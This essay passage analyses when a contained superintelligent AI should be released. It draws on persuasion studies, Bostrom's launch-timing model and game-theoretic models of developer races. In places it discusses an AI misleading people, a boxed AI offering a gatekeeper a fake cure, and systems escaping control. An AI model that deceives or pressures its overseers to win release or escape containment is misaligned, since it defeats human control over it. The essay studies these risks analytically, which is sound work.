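Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The figures for Claude and humans were 88.6% and 85.1% when the persuader argued for the correct answer, and 45.7% and 35.4% when the persuader argued for the wrong one. Claude's advantage was larger when it was misleading people, even though they stood to lose money by believing it. Its influence faded over repeated questions, but the human persuaders' influence did not. A keeper who talks to the same AI every day might also grow more resistant, though the quiz takers' adviser was often wrong, which may have helped them learn to resist it.

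*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion towards true and false beliefs, with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. Arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points, and the difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. A later conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level.

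The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects. But when the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the effect of its arguments for conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while the effect of its arguments against them stayed at about 11. Nearly all the theories were false, so requiring accuracy mostly weakened the arguments for them, which relied on falsehoods. If offers work the same way, making a boxed AI honest would weaken its offer of a fake cure much more than its offer of a real one.

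That is an extrapolation, because both studies measured what people answered or believed. Neither asked anyone to accept a serious risk in return for something valuable. An experiment on inducement would have to offer the gatekeeper a benefit he knew to be real, withhold it if he refused, and vary its size while keeping the arguments and the danger the same. Ambuehl's experiments did vary a real payment, but they involved no AI, and participants were deciding only about risks to themselves.

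## Bostrom's argument that refusing costs lives

A real gatekeeper cannot answer an appeal to the daily death toll as Alexei could, by declaring that nobody died in his game's imaginary world. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best for people now alive to launch a superintelligent AI that might cure ageing but might also kill everyone. Release here means what he calls launch, which is putting the system into general use, free to act in the world. He treats launch as a single event, though he expects the real process to be more gradual.

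About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have surgery. He prefers this to the Russian roulette comparison that opponents of superintelligence often make, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette goes home unharmed. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the operating table but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years in better health. The right time to operate depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

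Baum's chronically ill player had more reason than most people to accept a gamble. In Bostrom's view, everyone has a similar reason because everyone is going to die.

### Launch now or never

The simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allows only two choices. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy minus the median age. After a successful launch, new medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If *x* is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

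(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below 97.1%.

The lone gatekeeper's inequality also applies here, with a benefit of 1,360 extra years and a loss of 40. In the earlier example, a 5% risk was too high because the loss was 100 times the benefit. Here the benefit is 34 times the loss, so only a very high risk would outweigh it.

The cut-off depends heavily on how much launch would improve medicine. If launch added only 20 years of life, because ageing remained unsolved, the cut-off would still be a 33.3% chance of killing everyone (1 − 40/60). It would be 66.7% if life after launch were also twice as good as life now. Bostrom considers his 1,400-year estimate conservative, since a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but nobody can check it.

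### What a year of waiting has to buy

A gatekeeper who refuses today can still launch later, when safety research has made the system less dangerous. Suppose the risk of failure is now 20%. Bostrom assumes that each person's yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, before launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. Launching today would therefore give each person an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years of life.

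If the gatekeeper waits a year, 2.5% of people die and lose that prospect, an average loss of 0.025 × 1,120 = 28 years per person. People gain back about one year by living through the wait, so safety progress has to make up the other 27. Each percentage point off the risk adds 0.01 × 1,400 = 14 years, so the risk must fall by 27/14, or about 1.9 percentage points, over the year. If it falls more slowly than that, the gatekeeper should launch.

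In general, with *P* as the current risk, waiting pays as long as the risk falls each year by more than

*m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

At a risk of 50%, the required fall is about 1.2 percentage points a year. At 5% it is about 2.3 points, nearly half the remaining risk. At 97.1% it is zero, which matches the cut-off in the simpler model.

Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a constant fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, so each year's gain is smaller than the last. Writing *r* for −ln(1 − *g*), the fall in risk at any moment is *rP*. Setting this equal to the expression above gives the risk at which the gatekeeper should stop waiting:

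*P*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is 0.105 and *P*\* is 18.6%. A gatekeeper who starts at 20% risk reaches that threshold and launches after eight months, while one who starts at 80% launches after nearly fourteen years. If safety work removes only 1% a year, *P*\* rises to 69%. The gatekeeper then launches a system that will probably kill everyone, because waiting reduces the risk so slowly.

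These are the optimal delays from the same model:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
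| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work is fairly slow, because fast progress requires only a short delay and very slow progress is hardly worth waiting for.

The constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A rate of 1/40 gives the right average life expectancy, but it implies that 2.5% of people will die next year. The real figure is about 0.8% (170,000 deaths a day), because most people alive are still far from old age. With that figure, waiting at a risk of 20% is justified if the risk falls by a little over half a percentage point a year, instead of 1.9 points. The eight-month delay in the table becomes roughly ten years, even after accounting for the rise in the death rate as today's population ages.

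The average also obscures conflicts of interest. An 85-year-old with a one-in-five chance of dying each year should wait only if the risk from launching is falling by about 16 percentage points a year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that everyone would have after launch, so for now she loses nothing by waiting, even if safety research is making no progress. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, with Miller's dying gatekeeper as the extreme case. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favor an earlier launch. Many old people would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom expects young people's concern for their parents and grandparents to roughly cancel this out.

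Bostrom also considers the view that a life is complete at about seventy and that later years add little. This would make the best delay significantly longer, since the young would have more to lose and everyone would have less to gain. He rejects this view because people's low opinion of extreme old age may only reflect the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

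A gatekeeper who values years of life less the further off they are has less reason to gamble. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The cut-off for tolerable risk in the now-or-never model therefore falls from 97% to about 44%, even though the system is no more dangerous.

Bostrom then supposes that life after launch would be twice as good, which favours launching sooner, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, a gatekeeper facing a risk above about 34% should wait however good life after launch would be. A larger benefit gives the gatekeeper more reason to hurry, but also more reason to make sure of receiving it. An AI would therefore gain little by raising its offer from a thousand good years to a million, at least if the gatekeeper reasoned this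 way.

Bostrom's last adjustment is for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. He uses a formula from health economics in which doubling a lifespan makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so a gatekeeper who follows it would refuse the flip. The table adds these assumptions one at a time and assumes that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

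| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Even the cautious gatekeeper in the last row launches while the chance of killing everyone is still between 18% and 21%. The formula is based on studies of how people value the length of their own lives, which are weak evidence of how they would value a gamble with everyone's lives.

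### Holding the system back while studying it

So far, the gatekeeper could launch at any time. In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the years before the system exists from a deliberate pause afterwards, when the developer holds it back. This pause is a form of containment, and he thinks it is the most valuable time to wait. Safety researchers have to work with theories and weaker models until the system exists. During the pause, they can study the system itself under restrictions, look for ways it might fail, and use its abilities in the safety work. He calls the expected burst of progress a "safety windfall".

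In Bostrom's scenarios, safety work first reduces risk by 70% a year for 3.6 months, then by 25% a year for one year, then by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. A starting risk of 20% would fall to about 14% after the first stage and 10.5% after the second. If the system existed today and the third stage ran at 5%, it would be best not to pause at a starting risk of 1%, and to pause for 3.6 months at 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80%.

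Those pauses end exactly when one of the assumed stages ends, so the advice to pause briefly comes largely from the assumption that safety progress is fast at first and then slows. This is plausible, since researchers usually fix the easiest problems first, but Bostrom did not base the 70% or the 0.3 years on measurements. If the windfall took three years to arrive, the best pause could be much longer.

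The windfall is also a reason to build the system sooner. If the system is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, a gatekeeper who could control the speed of development should build it immediately and launch it 1.3 years later. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom also replaces the fixed launch date with a policy that depends on test results. The gatekeeper doesn't know the risk at the start and considers seven values, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing the test equals its current risk. By the first test, the gatekeeper's average estimate of the risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. After each result, the gatekeeper either launches or keeps working.

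If the system exists today, the expected wait under this policy ranges from 1.4 years when the starting risk is really 1% to 8.9 years when it is 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a second scenario, where the third stage of safety work goes faster, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. The gatekeeper is better off in both cases, though by less than 4%, partly because the tests can reveal a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

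Bostrom adds that tests help only if decision-makers let the results change their decision. Ambuehl's participants looked for more encouraging advice as the payment rose, and a gatekeeper who expects an enormous benefit from launch might similarly look for reassuring safety tests.

The leading developer could pause without anyone's permission by using up its lead over competitors. Bostrom finds this comparatively attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which might cover the first stage of the windfall but little of the second. He also says a wider pause could backfire by coming too early and discrediting later ones, moving the work to less scrupulous developers, or becoming a permanent ban. For such reasons, he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

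### Whether the cures require release

The now-or-never model compares launch with a world that gets nothing from superintelligence. A gatekeeper who can question a contained system and manufacture the drugs it designs has a better alternative to launch than that. If those drugs raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 200 years, the cut-off would fall from 97.1% to 1 − 200/1,400, or 85.7%. At 1,000 years, it would be 28.6%.

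Bostrom allows that anti-ageing treatments might come from specialised uses of AI that don't require full deployment, in which case launch should wait considerably longer. He models this by letting the death rate fall to 1/1,400 as soon as the system exists. With a starting risk of 50% and a discount rate of 3%, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a discount rate of 1.5%, the best pause is 14.9 years. He also models the opposite case, in which the first powerful systems make the world more dangerous and double the death rate. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause then shrinks from 1.3 years to under seven months.

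Bostrom thinks the dangerous case is more likely, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach most of the world. But trials would also delay treatments from a released system, and in his models everyone's death rate drops to that of a 20-year-old on the day of launch. A superintelligence that could run its own laboratories might speed up the trials. Release would then be worth only the time saved, which is much less than the value of the cure.

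Some readers complained that Bostrom models safety progress in four stages but never estimates the chance that people could live longer without superintelligence. When one reader raised cryonics (freezing bodies for later revival), Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. He added that weaker AI might speed up longevity medicine, which he sees as another reason to start any pause as late as possible.

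### Patients who have not agreed to the operation

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can also represent the expected share of humanity that launch would kill. One reader pointed out that the simplest model would then favour killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average of 42 years per person (0.03 × 1,400) exceeds the 40 they would otherwise expect. Most people would find that monstrous, but the reader argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse, since the surviving 3%, about 240 million people, could rebuild, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody.

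Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launch raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such risks are acceptable. The model leaves out inequality, for example, and his later models add some of the missing factors. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the consequences are the same. This distinction is more convincing for a bystander than for a gatekeeper, who would be deciding to expose everyone else to the danger, whereas the heart patient consents to risk only his own life.

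In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the lack of consent one of his main objections. He accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, and he is shocked that Bostrom never mentions the subject. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but can still use an analysis of the trade-offs. That is a fair defence of analysing the trade-offs, but it leaves open whose permission a gatekeeper should ask for.

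Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should move quickly, and the modest one is that his conclusions merely follow from one ethical assumption. Bostrom states the assumption early and disclaims policy advice near the end, but then offers his slogan as a possible practical implication. Häggström fears that policymakers will take the argument literally. He also fears that it will encourage Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to press ahead, though he offers no evidence that it has.

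In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than extra years of good life. They also want their children to be happy, want to understand the world they live in, and want the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but answered that concern for parents favors the opposite choice from concern for children, and that AI could explain the world better than anyone does now. He said the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had set aside.

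Concern for future generations could change the answer a great deal. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of what remains each year. In the undiscounted model, the best time to launch is after almost nine years, when the risk is 32% and average life expectancy is 774 years. One reader proposed a variation in which people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. They could then wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would be 16%, half as high.

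It is uncertain whether people would make that sacrifice, and neither side of the debate has asked them about the actual choice. Häggström guesses that most would find it absurd to accept any sizeable chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life, but he cites no survey. A commenter on the other side cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Bostrom pointed out that much less money goes to managing nuclear waste and preventing climate change than to amenities for the current population.

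Other readers questioned the two outcomes. The models assume that everyone receives the treatments and that nothing worse than death can happen. A launch that gave whoever controlled the AI power over most people could be worse than the models' worst case. Bostrom, on the other hand, mentions that a superintelligence with bad goals might not kill everyone, in which case the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher than his figures.

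### Counting people who do not yet exist

Bostrom's best-known earlier work on delay reached almost the opposite conclusion. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that every second of delay in colonising the local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. He still considered reducing the risk of extinction more important than speed, because extinction would waste everything humanity could achieve. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would waste only a tiny fraction of that potential. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

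In the 2026 model, when the risk is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by at least 1.9 percentage points. In the 2003 argument, a reduction of less than a ten-millionth of a point is enough. The required reductions differ by a factor of about 20 million, almost entirely because the 2003 argument counts future generations and the 2026 model does not. The two positions are consistent, since Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that someone concerned only with existing people would have to balance speed against safety. He does not now claim that this narrower view is correct, but calls it one possible part of a more plausible ethical view.

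A short model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom cites, makes the connection between these positions clearer. Binder's gatekeeper wants only to maximise the chance that humanity survives and flourishes. Humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes, λ, which a successful superintelligence would remove, and safety work lowers the risk of launch at a continuous rate *r*. The gatekeeper should launch once that risk has fallen to

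λ / (λ + *r*)

With λ at 0.1% a year and *r* at 10%, this is about 1%. Replacing humanity's extinction risk with an average person's 2.5% annual chance of dying gives 20%, close to Bostrom's 18.6% for similar safety progress. A gatekeeper concerned with the species and one concerned with people now alive who agree on every fact about the system can still differ twentyfold on when to release it.

Binder therefore warns that a new safety technique could reduce the risk enough for a self-interested gatekeeper to launch, while leaving it far above the level humanity as a whole should accept. For example, if the technique cut the risk from 25% to 15%, a gatekeeper with a threshold of 20% would launch. The technique would still have helped if that gatekeeper would otherwise have launched at 20%, but it would do harm if the system would otherwise have stayed contained until the risk was close to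 1%.

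## What a gatekeeper gains by refusing when rivals may release

The gatekeepers Bostrom and Binder describe decide for the whole world, because nobody else can launch the system. But another company or state may have a system with roughly the same benefits and dangers. A gatekeeper who refuses may then give up the benefit and still suffer the disaster if the rival releases its system. Release here means letting a system act freely, as in Bostrom's models, though the same calculation applies to opening a dangerous model to the public.

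### The test with a rival

The lone gatekeeper's inequality needs two more quantities. Let *r* be the chance that a rival releases a comparable system if the gatekeeper refuses, and *s* the share of the value *V* that the gatekeeper still receives in that case. Suppose also that either both systems would cause a disaster or neither would. Like the lone gatekeeper's test, this is only an illustration.

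Release is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*, as before. Refusal no longer scores zero. With probability *r* the gatekeeper faces the same danger and gets only part of the benefit, so refusal is worth *r*[(1 − *p*)*sV* − *pL*]. Release looks better when

(1 − *p*)*V*(1 − *rs*) > (1 − *r*)*pL*

With the earlier figures of a 5% risk, a marginal value of 10 and a loss of 1,000, and with *s* equal to one half, an 80% chance that the rival releases makes the left side 5.7 and the right side 10, so the gatekeeper should still refuse. At 90%, the left side is 5.2 and the right side is 5, so the gatekeeper should release. The better choice switches from refusing to releasing at about 89.5%, even though the system's risk and value haven't changed.

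A gatekeeper who only wants patients to have a cure, and does not care who supplies it, has an *s* of 1. Both sides of the inequality then contain the factor 1 − *r*, which cancels, leaving the same test as for a lone gatekeeper. A company that would lose its entire market has an *s* of 0 and should release once *r* passes 81%. A state that would lose as much from a rival's success as it would gain from its own has an *s* of −1 and should release once *r* passes 68%. Rivals therefore add to the pressure to release the AI for profit or strategic advantage, but give a purely charitable gatekeeper no new reason to release it.

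### When "they will do it anyway" is a bad reason

How much danger a second release adds depends on the source of the danger. If criminals could use either of two similar models to plan the same attack, the second release may add little. If a system might itself escape control, each release may be a separate chance of disaster. With two independent 5% risks, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, the second release adds 47.5 to the expected loss, while its owner gains at most 10, so the gatekeeper should refuse even if the rival is certain to release.

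Most real cases probably lie between these two. If *s* is one half, a gatekeeper gains 4.75 by joining a rival who has already released. Joining is worthwhile only if it adds less than about half a percentage point to the risk.

The inequality also assumes that the rival's decision is independent of the gatekeeper's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and Google hurried out a chatbot after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Suppose the two risks are independent, and the rival has a 40% chance of releasing if the gatekeeper refuses and a 90% chance if the gatekeeper goes first. The gatekeeper's release then adds 50 to the expected loss directly and another 22.75 through its effect on the rival.

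A gatekeeper may be wrong about *r*. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's own project. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) reports that Rotblat later concluded he had overestimated the German threat. Albert Einstein came to a similar view, saying that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb" (quoted in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*).

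Such a mistake can lead to a large loss. If the gatekeeper puts *r* at 95%, the inequality favours release by 5 to 2.5. If the true figure is 50%, it favours refusal by 25 to 7.1, and the gatekeeper loses an expected 17.9 by releasing. An error of this size is easy to imagine, because rivals are secretive and have reasons to exaggerate their progress.

### When both sides make the same calculation

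The rival also has a gatekeeper, who is trying to guess what the first one will do. Suppose both gatekeepers face the figures above, *s* is one half, and the danger is shared. The table gives the expected value to one gatekeeper. Like the inequality, it assumes that a gatekeeper who releases receives the full 10 whatever the rival does.

| | Rival refuses | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper refuses | 0 | −45.25 |
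| Gatekeeper releases | −40.5 | −40.5 |

Each gatekeeper does best by matching the other's choice. If both expect restraint, both refuse and nobody is harmed. But if they expect release, they both release, even though each would have preferred that neither did. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for a rabbit if they doubt their partners. In a prisoner's dilemma, each gatekeeper would release regardless of what it expected the other to do.

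*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that people have confused the two games. It divides them at the level of risk where a player with no rival would be indifferent about building the system, which is the lone gatekeeper's threshold. That is about 1% with the present figures, or 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. Below that risk, each side races regardless. Above it, an agreement to refrain needs only good evidence that the other side is keeping to it, without punishments. The author adds, in a reply to a reader, that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, refusing may be best whatever the other side does, as in the independent-risk case.

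Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Tan's players are already racing, and each assumes by default that the other will deploy. In the right-hand column of the table, the shared loss of 50 appears in both rows, so it doesn't affect the choice. Raising *L* from 1,000 to 100,000 would leave the gatekeeper preferring release by the same 4.75. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy even though the expected value is negative. This region grows with the size of the catastrophe, because a worse catastrophe gives more deployments a negative expected value without making anyone less willing to go first.

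The cancellation is correct when *r* is 1, but it weakens quickly as *r* falls. When *r* is 80%, the gatekeeper still counts a fifth of the expected loss, which was enough to justify refusing. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before any race has begun and can settle on restraint if the harm from a disaster would exceed the first mover's gain. The disagreement is largely about whether a rival's release is still in doubt.

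Tan proposes to change the payoffs by sharing the prize or by making whoever deploys liable for the harm. Sharing raises *s*, and when *s* is 1 the rival no longer affects the gatekeeper's decision. Liability falls only on the party that releases, so it does not cancel out when the gatekeeper compares releasing with refusing. Tan concedes that no court could collect after an extinction but expects the threat to deter beforehand. That seems optimistic for a company that believes it will either win or be dead, since it would not expect to pay damages in either case.

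Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same kind of self-defeating race between firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing towards AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

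### Racing to the Precipice

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed level of danger, but developers can reduce it by taking precautions, which take time. Keeping a finished system contained for another month of tests makes a disaster less likely but gives rivals a month to catch up. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model this trade-off with *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

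Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of care *k* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *k* wins. Its AI works with probability *k* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *k*, and the losers' precautions make no difference. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with no enmity is equally happy for anyone to win, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The quantity 1 − *e* corresponds to *s* in the gatekeeper's inequality.

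Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team trims its care by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *ke*. The cost is ε/*n*, because the extra danger matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Setting gain equal to cost gives

*k* = *µ* / (*en*)

or complete care if *µ* is at least *en*. The chance of disaster is 1 − *k*. These are the results of the three versions of the model when *µ* is 1, so that capability and care count equally:

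| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72.2% | 67.2% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every row, and adding teams raises it. However, adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than care and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

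Surprisingly, ignorance of capabilities is safest. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's care depends on its lead, Δ. Let *k* be the leader's level of care, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster, and *e* the enmity between teams. The runner-up can overtake only by taking Δ less care than the leader, which gives it an expected payoff of *k* − Δ, while losing gives it *k*(1 − *e*). It gains nothing by overtaking when *k* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader takes no more care than that. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 therefore runs a 70% risk of disaster, and two teams that discover they are level take no precautions.

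Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and steering research towards methods where skipping precautions brings little advantage. The percentages deserve little weight, because at full enmity the teams treat a disaster as no worse than coming second, whereas the gatekeeper in the earlier calculation counted its harm as a hundred times the value of release. The teams also choose their precautions once and cannot react when a rival slows down.

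### Rivals who can watch and respond

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager drop one assumption, that the team with the best score always wins, and let luck matter too. Teams that learn they are far apart then compete less, which usually outweighs the recklessness of teams that learn they are close. Publishing everyone's capabilities therefore makes the race less dangerous than if each state knew only its own, except when a small lead is nearly decisive. The race also becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with everyone.

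*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily, and once the leading firm's capability passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, but a lasting joint pause is not. If the danger is high, the equilibrium is instead pacing, in which the leader pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing can both be equilibria, as in the stag hunt.

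The size of the catastrophe therefore matters, contrary to Tan's result. A firm that pauses can count on its rival's wish to survive, and the rival can see that the firm has paused. Secrecy weakens this restraint because, if firms learn of each other's progress only after a lag, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues' favorable view of ignorance fits a race in which nobody can react, but AI companies do react to each other.

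*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one developer achieves by holding back alone. In its model, three laboratories are moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, each spends half its computing power on making models more capable, and the transition takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. If all three followed a common rule that served their joint interest, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. If only one follows the rule, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on making models more capable from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

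One laboratory's restraint reduces the risk by 27% as much as the common rule does, which is disappointing but far from nothing. Most of that reduction has little to do with how the rivals respond. Each laboratory contributes a third of the hazard, so if one nearly stopped and the others carried on as before, the risk would fall to about 61%. Gan in effect assumes that each laboratory poses a separate danger. If the danger were fully shared, the restrained laboratory would achieve much less.

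Rivals' responses are also hard to predict. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow down after a small act of restraint if the prize for leading is large, but speed up if the prize is small. The risk rises with the number of racing laboratories, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the chosen speed. The results are only as reliable as those inputs. With a racing risk of 25% instead, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8%, so acting together still helps when the initial risk is much lower.

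### People playing the race

All of these models assume that players calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people recruited online play a simple race in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a player who won or tied could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

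The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, but the rival's last move did. When a player had just chosen Safe and the two were level, an Unsafe move by the rival was associated with nearly double the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker, since the link between race position and risk-taking was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

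The findings about rivals are associations from an exploratory analysis done after the original predictions had failed, so they do not prove that one player's choice caused the other's. More important for gatekeepers, each player's gamble endangered only that player's own earnings, so people who matched a rival's risks could have stayed safe by refusing. The owner of a contained AI perhaps would not be safe even after refusing to release it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave the same game to leading language models, extended it to more than two companies, and found that the models followed more extreme policies than people did.

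### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous release can happen without enmity, a profit motive or a race. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. Each estimates the value of acting, with some random error. If acting would be harmful, most will see that, but the person with the most optimistic estimate decides whether it happens. They call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the value of the prize.

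If each of *N* gatekeepers has an independent chance *q* of wrongly favouring release, the chance that at least one of them releases is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If *q* is 5%, a single gatekeeper makes the mistake one time in twenty. The chance that at least one does so is 22.6% with five gatekeepers and 40.1% with ten, even though each is just as careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to the United States and China, but with only two gatekeepers the chance is still below 10%. The curse matters more as the number of capable developers grows.

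Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for sport and a touch of home. Many others could have done the same but had not. Another example is the *Progressive*, a magazine that pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s because its staff thought nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and each had kept it secret.

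The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If release needs the consent of five people and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block a good release 22.6% of the time. A company that gives several committees a veto makes a reckless release less likely but a mistaken refusal more likely.

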